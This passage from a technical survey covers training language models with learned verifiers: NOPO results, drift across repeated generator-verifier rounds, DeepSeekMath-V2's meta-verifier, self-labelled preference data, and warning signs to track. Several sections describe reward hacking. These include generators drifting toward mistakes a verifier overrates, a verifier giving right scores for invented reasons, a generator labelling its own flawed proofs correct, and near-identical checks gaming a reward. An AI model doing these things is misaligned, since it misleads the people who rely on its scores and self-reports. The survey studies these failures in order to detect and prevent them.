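$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Up to the factor of $2/\beta$, this is the term for incorrect solutions in the yes/no classification loss on DPO's implicit reward. The push against a solution weakens as its probability falls below the reference model's. With $\beta=0.1$, a solution whose log-probability is 10 units below the reference model's gets about half the original push.

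NOPO then multiplies the loss by the share of the group that the check accepted. If it accepted 4 of 16 solutions, the multiplier is 0.25. If it accepted none, the multiplier is zero, because the group contains no evidence that the model can do better. The accepted solutions affect how strongly NOPO lowers the probability of the rejected ones, but NOPO never directly raises the probability of the accepted ones. Before the generator moves away from the reference model, a rejected solution in the 4-of-16 example has a weight of −0.25, as in Dr. GRPO. NOPO is therefore close to Dr. GRPO without the updates from accepted solutions.

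Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with these incomplete checks and then tested it with full ones:

| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@16 | CodeContests pass@512 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@16 | LiveCodeBench pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

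GRPO was clearly better for a single answer, even though it had trained on some false positives. On CodeContests it led NOPO by more than 10 points. NOPO was ahead with 16 or more samples. With 512, it solved problems that the untrained model never did, while GRPO did worse than the untrained model. NOPO therefore makes most sense for a system that samples many programs and can choose well among them. The public tests can remove many of the wrong programs, but a verifier would still have to catch the wrong ones that pass.

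NOPO's gains also carried over to other programming benchmarks better than GRPO's. Models trained with NOPO on CodeContests had an average pass@16 of 29.5% on three other benchmarks, compared with 23.3% for those trained with GRPO and 23.7% for the model before this training.

NOPO was less effective when the check found few mistakes. The larger Qwen3-8B, used as both generator and checker, identified only 8.8% of its wrong solutions on OlympiadBench, and GRPO scored slightly higher than NOPO at pass@16 (77.0% to 76.5%). NOPO would also be a poor match for the rule-based checks common in mathematics, which err by rejecting right answers rather than by missing wrong ones, because it would train the generator against the right answers they reject.

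## Training generator and verifier together over repeated rounds

A trained verifier could replace the answer check in the training loop, which would extend the loop to proofs and other tasks without an answer to match. But without the answer check, which caught the verifier's mistakes in V-STaR's verifier-in-the-loop test, the generator would train on wrong solutions that the verifier overrates and learn to write more like them. At test time, such a mistake affects only one answer.

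Suppose a verifier gives correct solutions a score of 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.1, except for one kind of incorrect solution, which it gives 0.95. The generator initially writes this kind 1% of the time. In each round, we replace the generator with the optimal model from the derivation of DPO, using the verifier's score as the reward, the previous round's generator as the reference model and $\beta=0.1$.

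| Round | Correct | Overrated mistake | Average verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 92% | 8% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 12% | 88% | 0.94 |

The first round works well. After that, the average score can rise very little unless the generator makes the overrated mistake more often. In every round, the probability of that mistake relative to correct solutions grows by a factor of $e^{0.05/0.1}$, or about 1.65. Someone who tracked only the verifier's score would see steady improvement. Keeping the original generator as the reference model would hold accuracy at 92%, but it would also limit how much the generator could learn in later rounds.

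Real generators change in smaller steps, but as their solutions become less like the verifier's training data, new kinds of mistake appear, and the verifier may overrate some of those too.

### Frozen, retrained and shared verifiers

In the simplest design, researchers train the verifier once and then freeze it. In each round, the generator writes solutions and researchers use the verifier's scores to update the generator, but nothing corrects the verifier's errors.

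Retraining adds a step to each round, in which the verifier trains on labelled examples of the generator's latest solutions before scoring any more. PRIME uses labels from the answer check. This step helps only if the labels are more reliable than the verifier's own verdicts.

A single model can also both generate and verify solutions, as in Sareen and colleagues' method. This saves memory, and the verifier can improve along with the generator. However, the model may make the same errors in both roles. If it wrongly stops at 11 when solving Dean's problem, it will probably accept a solution that stops there.

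Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tested how much it matters whether the verifier keeps learning. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, trains one model in both roles without known answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the next step depends on how many of them agree:

- If at least 60% share an answer, that answer counts as correct. The model trains on it both as a generator and as a verifier.
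- If the most common answer has between 40% and 60%, it also counts as correct, but only the generator trains on it.
- If the most common answer has less than 40%, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. Among those that pass more than half of their checks, the most common one counts as correct. If none passes, the problem is skipped.

In a second run, Li and colleagues froze the verifier. Results were lower on all five benchmarks they compared. These are the figures for AIME 2025, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base:

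| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Frozen verifier | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Verifier that keeps learning | 18.2% | 47.0% |

The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed, while the error rate of the verifier that kept training fell. We would expect this from drift, but drift may not explain the whole difference. In the full method, the same weights learn to solve and to verify, so freezing the verifier also removes the verification half of the model's training, which may be useful in itself.

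### Learning to verify as training for the generator

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to judge their own solutions and then measured how well the models solved problems. At each step, the current model writes solutions and the answer check labels them. The program drops problems with no correct solution and builds a batch of half correct and half incorrect solutions from many different problems. Without this balance, a weak model could get most of the reward by always answering "incorrect". The model then judges each solution and is trained using GRPO, with a reward for verdicts that match the labels.

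Chen and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO training on problem solving and with three ways of combining the two tasks. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verifying only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
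| Verifying first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to verify solutions solved problems about as accurately as models trained to solve them, and their solutions were much shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model's solutions averaged 1,152 tokens after training on verification, compared with 4,458 after training on solving. Training on solving helped verification less. When the 3-billion-parameter model judged another model's solutions, its accuracy was 59.8% before training, 55.2% after training on solving and 65.7% after training on verification.

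One possible reason is that the model reasons before it gives a verdict, which often involves solving at least part of the problem again. It may also learn to detect its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues gave models the start of a solution with errors inserted and asked them to continue. The model trained on verification recovered from the errors clearly more often than the one trained on solving.

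Matching the solving-only runs may be a low standard, though, because training on solving may not have improved the model's MATH-500 score at all. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on that benchmark after training on solving and 74.7% after training on verification. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.5% for the same model with no further training, under somewhat different test settings.

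The answer check supplied the rewards in all of these runs, so the model could not increase its reward by writing wrong solutions that its own verifier would accept. The results support training one model to both generate and verify solutions, preferably in alternating phases, but they don't show that the model's verdicts could replace the answer check.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and proofs with no answer to match

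A proof has no final answer for a program to check, so the verifier has to judge the argument itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop built around such a verifier.

They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learns by GRPO to write a list of the problems it finds, followed by a score. If its score is $s'$ and the mathematicians' is $s$, the reward is

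$$1-|s'-s|$$

Under this reward, a verifier can still receive full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those grades to check whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a right score with an invented reason earns little or no reward.

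The meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. But the verifier was trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier, so the rise is only weak evidence that the analyses improved.

The generator writes a proof and then an evaluation of that proof. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on how closely the generator's own score matches the verifier's, multiplied by a meta-verification grade for the written evaluation. If that grade is 1, the rewards are:

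| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator scores it accurately | Generator claims a perfect proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The generator gets a higher reward for reporting a flaw in its proof than for leaving it out, and a higher reward still for fixing it. Shao and colleagues added this part of the reward because the generator tended to label its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found errors in them.

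Each round trains the verifier first. A copy of it then becomes the generator and learns to write proofs. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that has learned both tasks by rejection fine-tuning.

As the generator improves, its errors get harder to find, and the verifier needs labels for the new proofs. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians:

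1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, several meta-verifications vote on whether it is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a valid problem, the proof gets 1. The program discards the remaining unclear cases, or sends them to a mathematician.

Repeating the analysis makes these labels better than a single verdict. If the verifier detects a flaw 10% of the time, the chance that at least one analysis detects it is 57% with eight independent analyses and 99.9% with 64. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, the procedure will label proofs whose only flaws are of that kind as perfect, however many analyses it uses. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

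The strongest evidence comes from competitions, where mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. This took a lot of compute. For each problem, the generator wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

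Expert grades like these make it unlikely that the generator had mainly learned to fool its verifier. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is less convincing, because DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs. There was also no run with a frozen verifier or without the meta-verifier, so it isn't clear how much updating the verifier or adding the meta-verifier contributed.

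*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to science questions, using known answers for only 1% to 10% of them. One model writes both solutions and written checks, such as a test of whether a result is physically possible, and a separate, fixed model applies every check to every solution. On questions with known answers, a check's reward is the share of incorrect solutions it rejects, but that share becomes a penalty if the check rejects any correct one. On the rest, the method treats solutions that pass more than about 80% of the checks as correct. The model could exploit this by writing near-identical checks that almost every solution passes, so the method also rewards variety among the checks. Varied checks can still accept a wrong answer if they share an assumption.

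### The gap between self-made and true labels

Qi and colleagues measured how much a model loses by labelling its own preference pairs. They used logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Puzzles with more people are harder. Gemma 3 4B wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as correct if the model accepted it at least 60% of the time and as incorrect if the model rejected it at least 60% of the time. They then trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

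| Training | Accuracy on puzzles with 2 to 8 people |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Own labels, one round | 40.7% |
| Own labels, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own labels, easy puzzles then harder ones | 44.8% |
| True labels, one round | 46.6% |
| True labels, easy puzzles then harder ones | 53.3% |
| Own labels on easy puzzles, true labels on harder ones | 53.3% |

Three rounds of training on self-made labels did not quite match one round on true labels. However, one round on self-made labels followed by one on true labels did as well as two rounds on true labels. If known answers are scarce, it may be best to save them for the last round.

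The model was a poor verifier at first. In a test on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect ones. If each accepted solution were preferred to a rejected one chosen at random, about 30% of pairs would have a correct solution preferred to an incorrect one, and about 20% would have the reverse. After one round of training, the model accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions, which would change those figures to 53% and 7%. Learning to solve the puzzles had also made it a better verifier, which did not happen with Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model.

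The gap between self-made and true labels nearly closed for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Qi and colleagues had the model revise the solutions it rejected, using its own written feedback, and then paired each rejected solution with a revision it accepted. With these pairs it reached 52.8%, against 53.6% with true labels. However, the run with true labels had no revision step, so the comparison favours the self-made labels. Revision helped smaller models less. In a sample of 100 solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model's first revision corrected 27 wrong solutions but made 12 correct ones wrong.

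### A good verifier on the wrong task

A separate, stronger verifier can fail too. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used frozen Gemini models to score smaller models' answers to questions about images. Each small model generated four answers per question, then trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, the method raised accuracy from 65.4% to 75.0% on the questions used for training and from 65.0% to 73.0% on unseen ones. Lin then tried it on MMMU, which covers many university subjects, with three small models and two verifiers. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions but fell by 1.42 points on unseen ones. Lin calls this "silent negative transfer" because the fall can't be seen in the results on the training questions.

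The fall amounts to about three of the 200 unseen questions, so it is better evidence that the gain disappeared than that training did harm. The verifier wasn't the only cause of this loss, since even with correctly ordered pairs the gain shrank from 6.67 points on the training questions to 0.80 on unseen ones.

Lin separates the two causes by comparing the directions of DPO updates. Let $F$ be the cosine of the angle between the update from the verifier's pairs and the update from correctly ordered pairs on the same questions. Let $T$ be the cosine of the angle between correctly ordered updates on training questions and on unseen ones. A low $F$ means a misleading verifier, and a low $T$ means that even correct training carries over poorly. The verifier's update must point at least slightly in the right direction for unseen questions if

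$$\arccos F+\arccos T<90^\circ$$

On MathVista, the angles added up to about 79°. In one of the MMMU runs they added up to 140°, which is too large to guarantee that the verifier's update points in a helpful direction. The measured cosine between that update and the correct update for unseen questions was −0.13, so training was moving the verifier slightly in the wrong direction.

Reversed pairs do the most direct damage. At the start of DPO, a reversed pair's update is equal and opposite to that of the correctly ordered pair. The reversed pair's update becomes the larger of the two as the correct answer gains a lead in implicit reward. When that lead reaches 2, it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as large.

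Lin's remedy is to keep only the pairs whose preferred answer has a verifier score of at least 0.9. This turned an average loss of 1.42 points on unseen MMMU questions into a gain of 0.98. Selecting pairs by the gap between the two scores was less effective. A wide gap can result from a very low score for the rejected answer, even when the preferred answer is wrong. For one model, keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest-scoring preferred answers raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 52% to 87%, while keeping those with the largest gaps lowered it to 47%.

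### Skew in self-generated data

Repeated rounds of training can go wrong even when the correct answers are known. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on the models' own solutions to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Most of the correct solutions came from easy questions. Even with the 7-billion-parameter model, more than 500 of about 8,300 questions had no correct solution after ten attempts each.

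Many of the correct solutions were also repetitive. When Zhong and colleagues trained a model on the most repetitive correct solution to each question, its answers were longer and less often correct than those of a model trained on randomly chosen correct solutions. Training on the shortest solutions made answers shorter but lowered accuracy, so length alone is a poor way to choose training solutions.

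The 7-billion-parameter model then went through three rounds of DPO with the added SFT term. Its MedQA accuracy was 62.5% before the first round, 64.3% after it and 60.6% after the third. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving on average, from 38.1% to 43.9%, so repeated rounds don't always lead to a decline.

HSIR makes two changes to the data. If a failed solution states the right answer and then abandons it, the program cuts the text just after that answer and has the model give its final answer immediately. It also removes correct solutions whose hidden representations vary little, which is a sign of repetition. With both changes, the 7-billion-parameter model rose to 70.5% after three rounds. The cutting step could add some lucky guesses to the training data, since a model that wavers between the options of a multiple-choice question will sometimes name the right one.

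### Signs of trouble and how to measure them

The earliest sign of drift is usually a verifier score that rises while accuracy doesn't. Detecting it requires problems with known answers or expert grades, and fresh solutions from the current generator in every round, because old solutions would hide the drift. Li and colleagues tracked the share of training rewards that were correct. It fell to about 40% late in training when the majority answer always counted as correct, but stayed above 80% with their full method.

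Pass@k may also fall while pass@1 still looks good. In the same majority-answer training, Qwen3-4B's average pass@1 on six benchmarks rose from 31.3% to 32.7%, but its pass@16 fell from 63.3% to 51.3%. Measuring both on the same samples takes almost no extra work. A flat pass@k is less worrying, but it suggests a limit. In Qi and colleagues' three rounds of self-labelled training, pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, so the model had mostly become more consistent on puzzles it could already solve sometimes.

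Changes in length can appear around the same time, or earlier. Solutions may get longer because the model is learning to repeat itself, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiment. Their lengths can also become too uniform. Li and colleagues compared two runs designed to improve pass@k. The standard deviation of solution length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with true labels, but shrank to between 400 and 650 in the run that used majority answers as labels, where pass@k later fell. The average and spread of solution lengths are both worth tracking alongside accuracy, because longer solutions aren't always worse. Rewarding varied lengths made solutions longer and more accurate in Li and colleagues' work.

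The last sign is a gain that appears only on the training problems. Detecting it requires a test set that was not used to generate solutions, build pairs or choose settings. Unseen problems from the same source would have revealed Lin's MMMU failure, but some damage shows up only on a different subject. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K with DPO and the SFT term, its GSM8K accuracy rose from 91.4% after the first round to 91.9% after the third, while its MedQA accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.3%.
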